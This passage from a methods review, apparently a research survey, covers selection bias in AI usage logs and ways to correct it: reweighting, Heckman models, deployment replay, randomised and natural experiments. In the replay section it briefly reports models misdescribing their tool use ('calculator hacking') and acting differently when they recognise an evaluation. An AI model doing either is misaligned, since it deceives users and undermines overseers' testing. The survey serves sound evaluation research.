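Transcripts record new tasks, and only the parts done with AI, so they tend to overstate the gain in value. The trials are harder to place in this ranking because the developers listed their tasks when they already had AI but did not know whether they would be allowed to use it. METR's argument for a lower bound therefore depends on the developers and tasks missing from the trials, not on the ranking.

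METR applies the same reasoning to an Anthropic estimate from 2025 that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. The estimate assumed that Claude makes work five times as fast across tasks that account for 11% of wages. The fivefold figure came from requests people had actually made. If people give Claude short letters to translate but handle legal contracts themselves, translation as a whole has not become five times as fast.

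### Speed and value in workers' own estimates

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed. For value, the median reported gain ranged from 1.4x to 2x across three differently worded questions.

A small change in how someone spends the week can produce a gap like this. If a researcher spends 10% of the week building a website with AI that would take 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even though the website may add almost nothing to the research.

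The survey is better evidence that gains in speed and value differ than of how large either gain is. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

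### What the two bounds establish

Modest corrections bring the transcripts' time-saving factors of 1.5 to 13 close to the trial's savings of 4% and 18%. Suppose an employee's transcripts show a fourfold saving. If 47% of the estimated time without AI would have gone to work of no value, the useful saving is 2.1 times. If the time estimates were also 50% too long, it is 1.4 times. The returning developers' interval extends to a time saving of 38%, or 1.6 times, so a true uplift of 1.4 times would fit both studies.

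However, the two bounds describe different people doing different work, so they aren't limits on a single number. The lower one is also a noisy estimate whose interval includes a slowdown. Together they suggest that AI was probably saving programmers time by early 2026, but the saving could be a few per cent or severalfold. They don't justify treating a 13-fold time saving in a transcript as a 13-fold rise in productivity, or applying the 4% figure to the heaviest users of AI.

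Newer evidence suggests larger gains but measures them less directly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8 times. AI may also write longer code for the same function. If that code is 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from the first trial, Kwa's more cautious model gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

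AI coding tools can increase the amount of code developers write by more than the amount of software they finish. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted these tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but output rose by less, and for agents this was because of a bottleneck in code review. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise reports that developers with AI write much more code, but that releases of new software do not increase as much. Comparing whole firms avoids the problem of developers choosing which tasks to submit, although firms still choose when to adopt the tools.

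METR also examined Anthropic's research as a whole and found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

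None of these newer studies times the same kind of task with and without AI. METR's November pilot, which assigned everyone the same task, compared two AI models and had no group working without AI. Kwa writes that a randomised trial of AI's effect had not been possible because developers preferred to use AI.

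## Statistical corrections for existing logs

When a trial isn't possible, analysts can try to correct the existing log. They need outside information about the tasks missing from it and an assumption about how those tasks differ from the logged ones.

### Reweighting

Reweighting lets each logged task stand in for similar tasks that users did not submit. The analyst sorts tasks into kinds by recorded characteristics, such as topic and length, and estimates the submission probability e for each kind. Each logged task then counts 1/e times. With Y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the corrected success rate is

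(sum of Y/e over the logged tasks) / (sum of 1/e over the logged tasks)

The table applies this to the old model in the three-group example, where users submit all the easy tasks, 40% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones.

| | Logged tasks | Successes | Weight | Weighted tasks | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 360 | 1 | 400 | 360 |
| Medium | 120 | 60 | 2.5 | 300 | 150 |
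| Hard | 15 | 1.5 | 20 | 300 | 30 |
| Total | 535 | 421.5 | | 1,000 | 540 |

The corrected rate is 54%, which is the true rate. The uncorrected rate was 78.8%.

This works only if, among tasks of the same kind, those the model would complete are no more likely to enter the log than those it would fail. Suppose users can tell which hard tasks are promising and submit only those, so that the model succeeds on 40% of the hard tasks in the log. The 15 hard tasks then contribute six successes, which count as 120, and the corrected rate is 63%. The true rate is still 54%, because the model would succeed on only 24 of the other 285 hard tasks. Analysts can't detect the error from the log, because a model that succeeded on 40% of all hard tasks would produce the same records.

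*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares corrected estimates with a known correct value. It examines tests of whether a model's answer follows its written reasoning, which can give a distorted result if they include only the problems that the model solved. The measure was 50.7% across all problems and about 58% across the solved ones. Reweighting the solved problems by their number of steps gave 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the gap, and a more flexible version gave 55.5%, which removed 34%. No problem had a weight above 3.8, so extreme weights do not explain why so much of the gap remained. The number of steps probably captured only part of what made a problem hard to solve.

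Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Analysts often measure the loss with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the log in the table, this is 1,000² / (400 × 1² + 120 × 2.5² + 15 × 20²), or about 140. By this rule of thumb, the 535 logged tasks carry as much information as about 140 equally weighted ones. Each hard task stands for 20, so one more success among the 15 would raise the corrected rate by 2 percentage points.

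Analysts sometimes cap the weights to limit this problem. A cap of 10 would raise the effective sample size to 273, but it would also give the hard tasks half their correct weight, making the corrected rate 61.8%. An analyst who wrongly believed that users submit 10% of hard tasks would make the same error.

### Overlap

Reweighting requires overlap, which means that every kind of potential task has some chance of appearing in the log. If users submit no hard tasks, the log has none to reweight. The remaining 520 tasks give a corrected rate of 72.9%, which is right for easy and medium tasks but not for all 1,000 potential tasks. Without further assumptions, the analyst can say only that the overall rate lies between the worst-case bounds of 51% and 81%.

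This problem does not show up in the effective sample size, which would be 426 out of 520 tasks, or 82%, compared with 26% when the log contained a few hard tasks. The figure looks better because the most informative tasks are missing from the log.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used one language model's logged responses to estimate how well other models and prompts would do. It gave each response more weight if the other system was more likely to have written it. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%. Yet the estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The logged model had seldom written responses typical of the other systems. Only 19% to 49% of its responses fell within a range that covered 90% of theirs.

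Generating new responses to the same prompts worked much better. A model grader, which the researchers had calibrated against a small set of more trusted labels, ranked the pairs correctly 94% of the time. A company can do this with any prompt in its log, but not with prompts that users never sent.

### The older case of recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have a similar problem because people mostly rate things they expected to like. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested reweighting on such ratings, partly by simulation. They filled in a table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then hid about 95% of it, leaving high ratings visible far more often than low ones.

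The researchers compared several sets of predicted ratings. One set wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. Another wrongly gave five stars to some four-star films, and its true average error was 0.026 stars. On the visible ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173 respectively, so the worse predictions looked better. Reweighting recovered both true values, but here the researchers knew the exact probability that each rating was visible.

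Schnabel and colleagues also used real ratings from Yahoo's music service, where 15,400 users had rated songs they chose and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. The researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the weights and tested on the rest. A recommender trained on the reweighted ratings had a mean squared error of 0.989, compared with 1.891 without reweighting.

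In a simulated coat shop, the weights were estimated from the characteristics of shoppers and coats, without any random ratings. The error fell by only 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093, compared with 48% for Yahoo. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the random ratings probably contributed to Yahoo's larger reduction.

AI companies have no list of their users' potential tasks, so they can't count the ones missing from their logs. A music recommender system can count the user-song pairs with no rating because it has a list of every user and every song. A catalogue such as O*NET describes kinds of work, but not how often each comes up or how hard the individual tasks are. A random sample of potential tasks would supply the missing information, but a company with such a sample could measure the success rate on it directly and wouldn't need to correct the logs.

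### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines reweighting with predictions. The analyst builds a model that predicts the chance of success, m, from a task's recorded characteristics, and averages the predictions over all N potential tasks. The reweighted log then supplies a correction for the prediction errors:

average of m over all potential tasks + (1/N) × sum of (Y − m)/e over the logged tasks

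Suppose the analyst predicts success rates of 80% for easy tasks, 50% for medium ones and 30% for hard ones. The average prediction is 56%. In the log, the success rate on easy tasks was 10 points higher than predicted, which adds 40 successes per 1,000 potential tasks. The rate on hard tasks was 20 points lower than predicted, which removes 60 after reweighting. The correction is therefore minus 2 points, and the estimate is 54%.

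Correct weights therefore make up for wrong predictions. If the predictions are correct, the errors in each group average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is off only if both are wrong. With the predictions above and a weight of 10 instead of 20 for hard tasks, the estimate would be 57%.

The method does not help when users choose promising tasks for reasons the log does not record. If 40% of the hard tasks in the log succeed, the predictions and the correction both use 40% as the success rate for all hard tasks, and the estimate is again 63%.

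In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) used this approach to estimate how people would rate an AI system's responses when the available raters and conversations differ from those in deployment and some raters drop out. Their predictions rely partly on ratings from a language model playing a person with given characteristics. They assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in the available data and in deployment.

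The researchers tested the method on two sets of real conversations, with simulated differences between the samples. GPT-5 stood in for human raters in the first set, and the second had real human ratings. Their best estimator's 95% intervals contained the true average 93% of the time in the first set and 86% in the second, compared with 0% and 7% for plain reweighting. Estimating weights from text is difficult, and bad weights can add more error than they remove. In the first set, plain reweighting was off by 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the uncorrected average was off by only 1.3.

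### Corrections applied to language-model logs

Few studies have applied these methods to real logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to estimate how often users leave because a model refused their request. Comparing refused and answered requests directly exaggerates the effect, since models mostly refuse risky requests and people who make those tend to leave early anyway. Language models' outputs are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation in a doubly robust estimate that adjusts for the prompt's content and a risk score.

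Before correction, a refusal by Koala, an early open model, appears to cut the share of users who continue by 21 percentage points. The adjusted estimate is 3 points, and its interval includes zero. Kireyev examined 19 combinations of model and dataset, 13 of which had enough data. In seven of those 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 points.

The analysis excluded Llama-2-13b-chat for lack of overlap. The model refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated chance of refusal was above 90%, which left too few similar prompts that it had answered. Kireyev points out that the models with the strictest safeguards can be the hardest to study this way.

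Four estimation methods mostly gave similar results. But they all assume that the prompt's content and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. Kireyev had no experiment to check this against.

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) studied how to compare models when users choose which one to use. For example, someone who likes short summaries may pick a terse model and also rate it highly. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that single replies can be compared fairly by running a small experiment that assigns models at random and rerunning each model on stored prompts. The comparison doesn't depend on the log, but the log can make the estimates more precise.

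A test of combining log records with randomised ratings used summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles, with simulated users. It measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised ratings, adding 2,000 log records reduced the shortfall from 0.0170 to 0.0128. With 200 randomised ratings, using the ratings alone did slightly better, with a shortfall of 0.0121.

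Other attempts are more limited. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) corrects for who chose to leave ratings, but its sample is small and the researchers had to reconstruct the probabilities used to calculate the weights. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) matches similar moments in conversations and describes its results as adjusted associations, not causal effects. None of these studies, including the simulated test by Morandi and Viswanathan, checks a correction against tasks that users had chosen not to give the AI.

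### Heckman's two equations

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, developed a method that allows for unrecorded reasons behind selection, and applied it to women's labour supply, where researchers see the wages only of women who have jobs. Adapted to a log, the model has two equations:

- Submission: a user submits a task if Zγ + v > 0.
- Success: Y = Xβ + u, which the log shows only for submitted tasks.

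X holds the recorded characteristics that affect success and Z those that affect submission, while β and γ are the sizes of their effects. Everything unrecorded goes into u and v. If users know more than the analyst about which tasks will succeed, u and v are correlated. If both follow a normal distribution, the average success rate among submitted tasks is

Xβ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(Zγ) / Φ(Zγ)

Here ρ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of u, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Φ(Zγ) is the submission probability, so λ falls towards zero as users submit more of their tasks. The analyst first estimates the submission equation, then calculates λ for each logged task and adds it to the success equation as a variable.

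To separate selection from success, the analyst needs a variable in Z that affects whether users submit a task but does not itself affect whether the task succeeds. Suppose a company offers a randomly chosen half of its users a lower price, and each half has 1,000 potential tasks of the same kind. At the full price, users submit 200 tasks and 75% succeed. At the lower price, they submit 500 and 60% succeed. The 300 extra tasks must have a success rate of 50%, so users paying full price were holding back tasks that were less likely to succeed.

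Heckman's formula extends this pattern to the tasks that nobody submits at either price. λ is 1.40 when users submit 20% of their tasks and 0.80 when they submit 50%. The success rate is 15 points higher at 20% than at 50%, so ρσ is 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25. The success rate for all 1,000 tasks is then 60% − 0.25 × 0.80, or 40%.

The 50% figure for the extra tasks requires only that the price doesn't affect success. The 40% figure also depends on assuming a normal distribution. If the 500 tasks that nobody submits would succeed half the time, the overall rate would be 55%. The linear equation is also only a rough fit, because success is a yes-or-no outcome.

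Each real candidate for the extra variable could fail:

- A price change can alter how people work. Users who pay more per request may write more careful prompts, which raises success directly. If the company changes the price when it releases a new model, the model changes success too.
- A usage limit may lead people to pack several jobs into one prompt, or to run out of messages before they can correct a mistake. Both would lower success on the tasks they do submit.
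- An outage at a rival company brings in extra tasks, but from people who are less familiar with the model and may prompt it badly.

Randomising the price makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but the price can still change how they write prompts. Estimating the submission equation also requires data on tasks that users did not submit. The 1,000 potential tasks per group in the example were an assumption, because no log contains that number.

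### Applying a result to other users

A hospital or law firm may want to know whether a success rate from a public chatbot will hold for its own staff. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can transfer a finding from one population to another, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

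effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

An analyst of logs can do the same with task types instead of ages. The method works when the two populations differ only in their mix of tasks and the log records the characteristics that matter.

Adjusting for a recorded characteristic can go wrong when it is only a stand-in for the one that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine researchers who know people's language skills but not their ages. If New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier than the people studied, the two groups differ in skill but not in age, and adjusting for skill would introduce an error.

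Reweighting a log by prompt length could make an estimated success rate less accurate. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of simple tasks and 40% of hard ones. On a public chatbot, 80% of long prompts and 10% of short prompts contain hard tasks, so the model succeeds on 50% of long prompts and 85% of short ones. With equal numbers of long and short prompts, its overall success rate is 67.5%. At a law firm, all prompts are long because software adds a long template to each one. Only 20% of the firm's tasks are hard, so the true success rate there is 80%. Reweighting the public log to match the firm's prompt lengths gives 50%, which is much further from the firm's true rate than the uncorrected 67.5%.

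The data alone cannot show whether an adjustment is valid, because the same figures can fit several explanations of why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask researchers to draw a selection diagram, which shows what causes what and marks each place where the populations may differ. Analysts can adjust for a difference in the mix of tasks, but they can adjust for a difference in how a given task leads to success only if they have measurements that account for it. If the firm's lawyers check every step and the chatbot's users don't, reweighting the public log won't show how much the checking helps.

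Analysts also have to be careful when reweighting on anything the model influences, such as the number of turns in a conversation. A better model needs fewer corrections from users, so reweighting its conversations to match an older model's turn counts would give too much weight to the ones that went badly.

Kireyev's results show how much the effect of a refusal can depend on the users. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o reduced continued use by 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic, but by 2.9 points in a sample with extra risky prompts. Kireyev advises companies to measure the effect on their own users instead of using either number. When a diagram does not allow an exact transfer, it may still put bounds on the answer. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a method for calculating such bounds on a model's performance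 in a new population.

### How much hidden selection would overturn a result

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong unrecorded selection would have to be to overturn a finding. Suppose an analyst concludes from the reweighted 54% that the model succeeds on more than half of all potential tasks. Users may be r times as likely to submit a medium or hard task that would succeed as one of the same kind that would fail. Dividing the observed odds of success by r gives the true odds, and the overall success rate becomes

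36% + 30% × 1/(1 + r) + 30% × 1/(1 + 9r)

The 36% comes from the easy tasks, which are all in the log. When r is 1, there is no hidden selection and the total is 54%. When r is 1.5, the total falls to 50%, so slightly stronger selection would overturn the conclusion. The weaker claim that the rate is above 45% would hold until r reached about 2.8.

Whether an r of 1.5 is large depends on how well users know their tasks. When users submitted only promising hard tasks, r was 6 for those tasks. In the comparison between Anthropic's API data and METR's tests, an r of 1.75 was enough to explain the gap and seemed plausible. The claim that the model succeeds on more than half of potential tasks is therefore fragile.

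Kireyev ran a similar analysis on the refusal estimates. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of refusal between matched conversations. Kireyev treats a result as no more than suggestive if multiplying those odds by less than 1.5 could overturn it.

Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, developed a version for weighted surveys. In a poll of Michigan before the 2020 US presidential election, the Democratic lead was 7.25 points before weighting and 4.57 after. The actual lead was 2.78, so weighting removed 60% of the error. The rest could be chance, since the weighted estimate had a standard error of 2.56 points, or it could come from something missing from the weights, such as interest in politics. Hartman and Huang show that the bias from leaving out such a factor is

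ρ × √(var(Y) × var(w) × R² / (1 − R²))

After scaling the weights to average 1, the analyst can compute their variance, var(w), and the variance of the outcome, var(Y), from the data. The analyst has to assume values for R², the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the error in the actual ones, and ρ, the correlation between that error and the outcome.

In the three-group example, var(Y) is 0.167 and var(w) is 2.82. If R² were 0.1, a correlation of 0.17 would be enough to make a true rate of 50% look like 54%. The same hidden factor would cause a smaller error if the weights varied less.

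Hartman and Huang judge whether such an unrecorded factor is plausible by comparing it with recorded ones. For example, an analyst could leave topic out of the weights, see how large R² and ρ become, and ask whether users' private knowledge of their tasks is likely to matter more than topic does.

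## Collecting data in which users do not choose the tasks

Reweighting and the other corrections depend on assumptions about tasks that never reached the log. Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by collecting data in which chance, an outside event or the researchers determine which tasks a model works on.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company can compare two models on the same tasks by running requests from its log through the newer model. OpenAI described such "production evaluations" in December 2025 and published a larger version, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A model grader checks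 the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations to show how well the simulated replies predicted the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

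Replay predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. Williams and colleagues point out that replay was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change always misses by at least that factor in those cases, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change.

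Replay holds the tasks fixed, but users chose those tasks for the old model. In the earlier three-group example, the new model would succeed on 89% of the replayed tasks. This is a poor forecast of the success rate in its own log, which is 77% because users give the new model harder tasks. Running the new model on requests from both before and after its release would measure how much this change in tasks affects its success rate.

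Williams and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-5.4. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the change in users' requests would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the product, which engineers can probably reduce. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from its predecessor, and Williams and colleagues warn that a model with new abilities could change users' requests much more.

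Later turns cause another problem, because they contain users' reactions to the old model. Suppose 100 people each ask for a piece of code. The old model gets it right the first time for 60 of them, and the other 40 each send four more messages. Of the 260 messages in the log, 62% then follow a failure. If the new model gets it right the first time for 90 people, and the other ten each send four more messages, only 29% of its real messages will follow a failure. A replay that samples logged messages at random would therefore test too often how well the new model repairs the old one's mistakes. Williams and colleagues replay only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts.

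Agents are harder to replay because their tool calls depend on files and websites that have since changed. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, and asked GPT-5.4 to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

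Replayed requests also look less like a test. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with nearly all conversations from traditional tests. A model is therefore less likely to behave differently because it recognises an evaluation.

The ChatGPT replays left out business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Outside researchers cannot access the ChatGPT conversations that were included, but they can replay public ones. Replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. WildChat's users made their requests in 2023 and 2024, to much weaker models.

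### Assigning models at random

Chatbot Arena sends each visitor's prompt to two randomly chosen models and hides their names until the visitor has voted for the better reply. Visitors therefore cannot save their hard questions for the stronger model. In the earlier example of Opus and Sonnet, users saved their hard tasks for Opus, which made it look worse. If the tasks had been assigned at random and half of them were hard, Opus would have succeeded on 70% of its tasks and Sonnet on 62.5%.

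A company can run a similar comparison during a staged release by giving the new model to a random share of requests or users. If the company randomizes by request and users can't tell which model they have, both models get a similar mix of tasks. In the three-group example, the new model then beats the old one by about 10 percentage points, as it would in a replay.

If an experiment instead assigns models to users at random and lasts for months, people with the new model learn what it can do and bring it harder tasks. In the same example, their success rate falls below the old model's, although they get more done. Experimenters who use this design should therefore count successes per user as well as per request.

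Neither version measures how the models would do on tasks that nobody submits. The result also depends on who uses the service. For example, many people visit Chatbot Arena to test models. If participants know they may be randomly assigned to work without AI, they may withhold tasks, as developers did in METR's second trial.

Companies can also assign access to AI, but people still choose when to use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba that gave customer-service agents an AI assistant, which they used in about 21.5% of chats. Comparing those chats with the rest would reintroduce selection bias, since agents might use the assistant more for easy questions or more for difficult ones. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of having access, whether or not agents used the assistant, separately from the effect of using it.

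The second effect can be calculated from the first if access makes no difference to chats in which agents ignore the assistant. For example, if access shortens the average chat by 12 seconds, the assistant must shorten the chats in which agents choose to use it by an average of 56 seconds (12/0.215). This figure does not measure how much the assistant would have helped in the other chats.

### Bans, outages and price changes

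Sometimes an outside event changes who can use AI, which gives researchers a natural experiment. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months around the ban. They subtracted the change in developers' activity in France and Portugal from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if activity had fallen from 100 to 96 in Italy and risen from 100 to 102 in the other two countries, the estimated effect of the ban would be minus 6.

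In one study, a ChatGPT ban reduced developers' output by 6.4%, counting new projects, code changes and pull requests. Enthusiasts and sceptics lost access on the same day, so the result does not depend on who had chosen to adopt ChatGPT. But the 6.4% is an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a third of them had been using it and the ban affected nobody else, the users' output would have fallen by about 19%. The data also do not show which tasks users had been giving ChatGPT.

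An earlier analysis of the same ban compared the four days before it with the four days after and found no overall effect on output. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, because software projects move through cycles of design, coding and testing. But a longer window gives other differences between the countries more time to affect the result.

Outages are shorter than the ban but far more common. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 of them at 30 AI providers and compared them with data from Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both when automated traders release a new trading program and when the program trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was just as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. The same accounts released other kinds of program at the usual rate,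 and most trading by existing programs continued as normal.

This is good evidence that many of these traders write code with AI, even though the blockchain does not record which tools they use. It is weaker evidence of how much AI adds to their output. The rebound suggests that outages delayed at least some releases rather than preventing them. People without AI for a day may wait for it to return, whereas people without it for a year would find other ways to work.

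Model releases can also serve as natural experiments. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses model upgrades in Claude Code, along with a suspension, to study developers' public pull requests. To identify the model, the researchers kept only pull requests whose description named exactly one Claude model, so developers who delete the line naming the model drop out of the data.

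A price cut is easier to interpret in one respect, because it can change who uses a model without changing the model. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) separates price cuts, model releases and events that combine the two, and reports robust effects for the releases. An analyst who pooled all three could not tell whether an effect came from better technology or from more people using it.

### Sampling tasks from a list of work

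Researchers can also take tasks from a catalogue instead of from users. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) started with 18,786 tasks in O*NET. GPT-4 screened out tasks on which AI would save less than 10% of the time they take, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of the remaining tasks, and five models answered each example. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

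The first version of the study, from March, used more than 17,000 ratings. In it, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the best models' success rate on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% by the third quarter of 2025.

The July version has 60,845 ratings, covering 6,648 tasks and 41 models. In this version, the success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. For comparison with the first version, the July estimate of how success changes with task length implies rates of roughly 58% and 68% on 3.5-hour tasks. The larger sample shows higher success rates than the first version but a smaller improvement.

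In both versions, success falls slowly as tasks get longer. In the July data, starting from a 60% success rate, tasks ten times as long succeed about 6.6 percentage points less often. The slope of the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to METR's data implies a drop of about 26 points.

Success falls similarly slowly in Claude.ai chats, where users' choice of tasks or their corrections could explain it. In this data, nobody picked a task because a model seemed likely to do it well, and nobody corrected the answers, yet the curve is still fairly flat. Selection and corrections may have raised success in the chats, but a flat curve doesn't prove that either did.

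The type of work may matter more. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, whereas a report with a weak paragraph can still be acceptable. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data.

Several kinds of selection remain:

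- The GPT-4 screen removed 37% of the tasks. Models succeeded on 60% of the tasks in the sample, but if they failed at everything the screen removed, their success rate on the full catalogue would be about 38%.
- Workers picked a task from a list for their occupation. They may have chosen ones that were familiar or easy to judge.
- Every example contains all the information needed to solve it. In a real job, finding that information can be most of the work.
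- The sample may over-represent occupations whose workers are easy to recruit for surveys. Mertens and colleagues suggested in March that the other occupations may also be harder to automate.

A catalogue also counts a daily task and an annual task equally. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task that someone does 20 times a month, and 40% at a task they do once a month. The average over the two tasks is 60%, but the model would succeed 78% of the times the person does either task. The raters also reported how often they do each task, so researchers could weight the results by frequency.

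### The same questions from real users' accounts

Tests like these usually send each prompt to a model that has no record of earlier conversations, whereas real users' accounts may store their past chats and preferences. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares replies to the same 13 prompts in these two settings. The researchers had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the prompts into their own accounts, and also sent the prompts directly to the same models.

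The replies from users' accounts varied more than the direct replies. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the direct replies and 35% of those from users' accounts. On one medical question with four answer options, the replies from users' accounts included all four.

The researchers deliberately chose four test questions on which the models' answers already varied, so those questions cannot show how much accuracy changes in general. They therefore also ran 514 questions with ten simulated users, adding old conversations or a personal profile to each prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for the simulated users than in any of the direct runs. A single model's scores varied across the simulated users by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

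Fixing the questions therefore does not guarantee that users will get the same results as direct requests to the model. Personal history may not explain the whole difference, because chat products also add their own instructions and tools, which a direct request may lack.

### Asking people about the tasks they kept back

The most direct way to learn about unsubmitted tasks is to ask the people who had them. Anthropic's June report comes close to doing this. It linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to a random sample of up to 20 of each user's sessions. Respondents estimated what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and their estimates were generally higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude.

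This gap is not a reliable count of tasks that Claude could do but never received. Anthropic notes that nobody does every task listed for their occupation and that the survey disproportionately reached heavier users of AI. The answers are also respondents' beliefs, which may be wrong. Users who hand over whole tasks gave higher estimates, perhaps because they had seen Claude succeed or because people who already trust AI delegate more.

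Survey respondents also named tasks they thought AI would never be able to do. They most often mentioned judgment and knowledge of the situation, and experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. This helps explain why managers use Claude mostly for work other than management. But people have other reasons not to submit a task. It may be confidential, too quick to be worth explaining, or enjoyable.

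A better survey would ask people to list their recent tasks, say which ones they gave to AI, and explain why they kept the rest. Researchers could then test a model on a random sample of the tasks people kept. Suppose 200 people list ten tasks each. They gave 600 of the 2,000 to AI, and 75% of those succeeded. The researchers test 100 of the other 1,400, and the model succeeds on 40. The estimated success rate for all the tasks is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 40%, or 50.5%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Selection bias therefore raises the success rate in the log by about 25 points.

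Neither Anthropic nor Mertens and colleagues took this last step. It would be expensive, because the researchers would need each person's files and someone able to judge the result. People would also forget some tasks and refuse to share others.

The table compares the designs by which of the filters between a potential task and a published figure they remove.

| Design | Filters removed | Selection that remains |
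|---|---|---|
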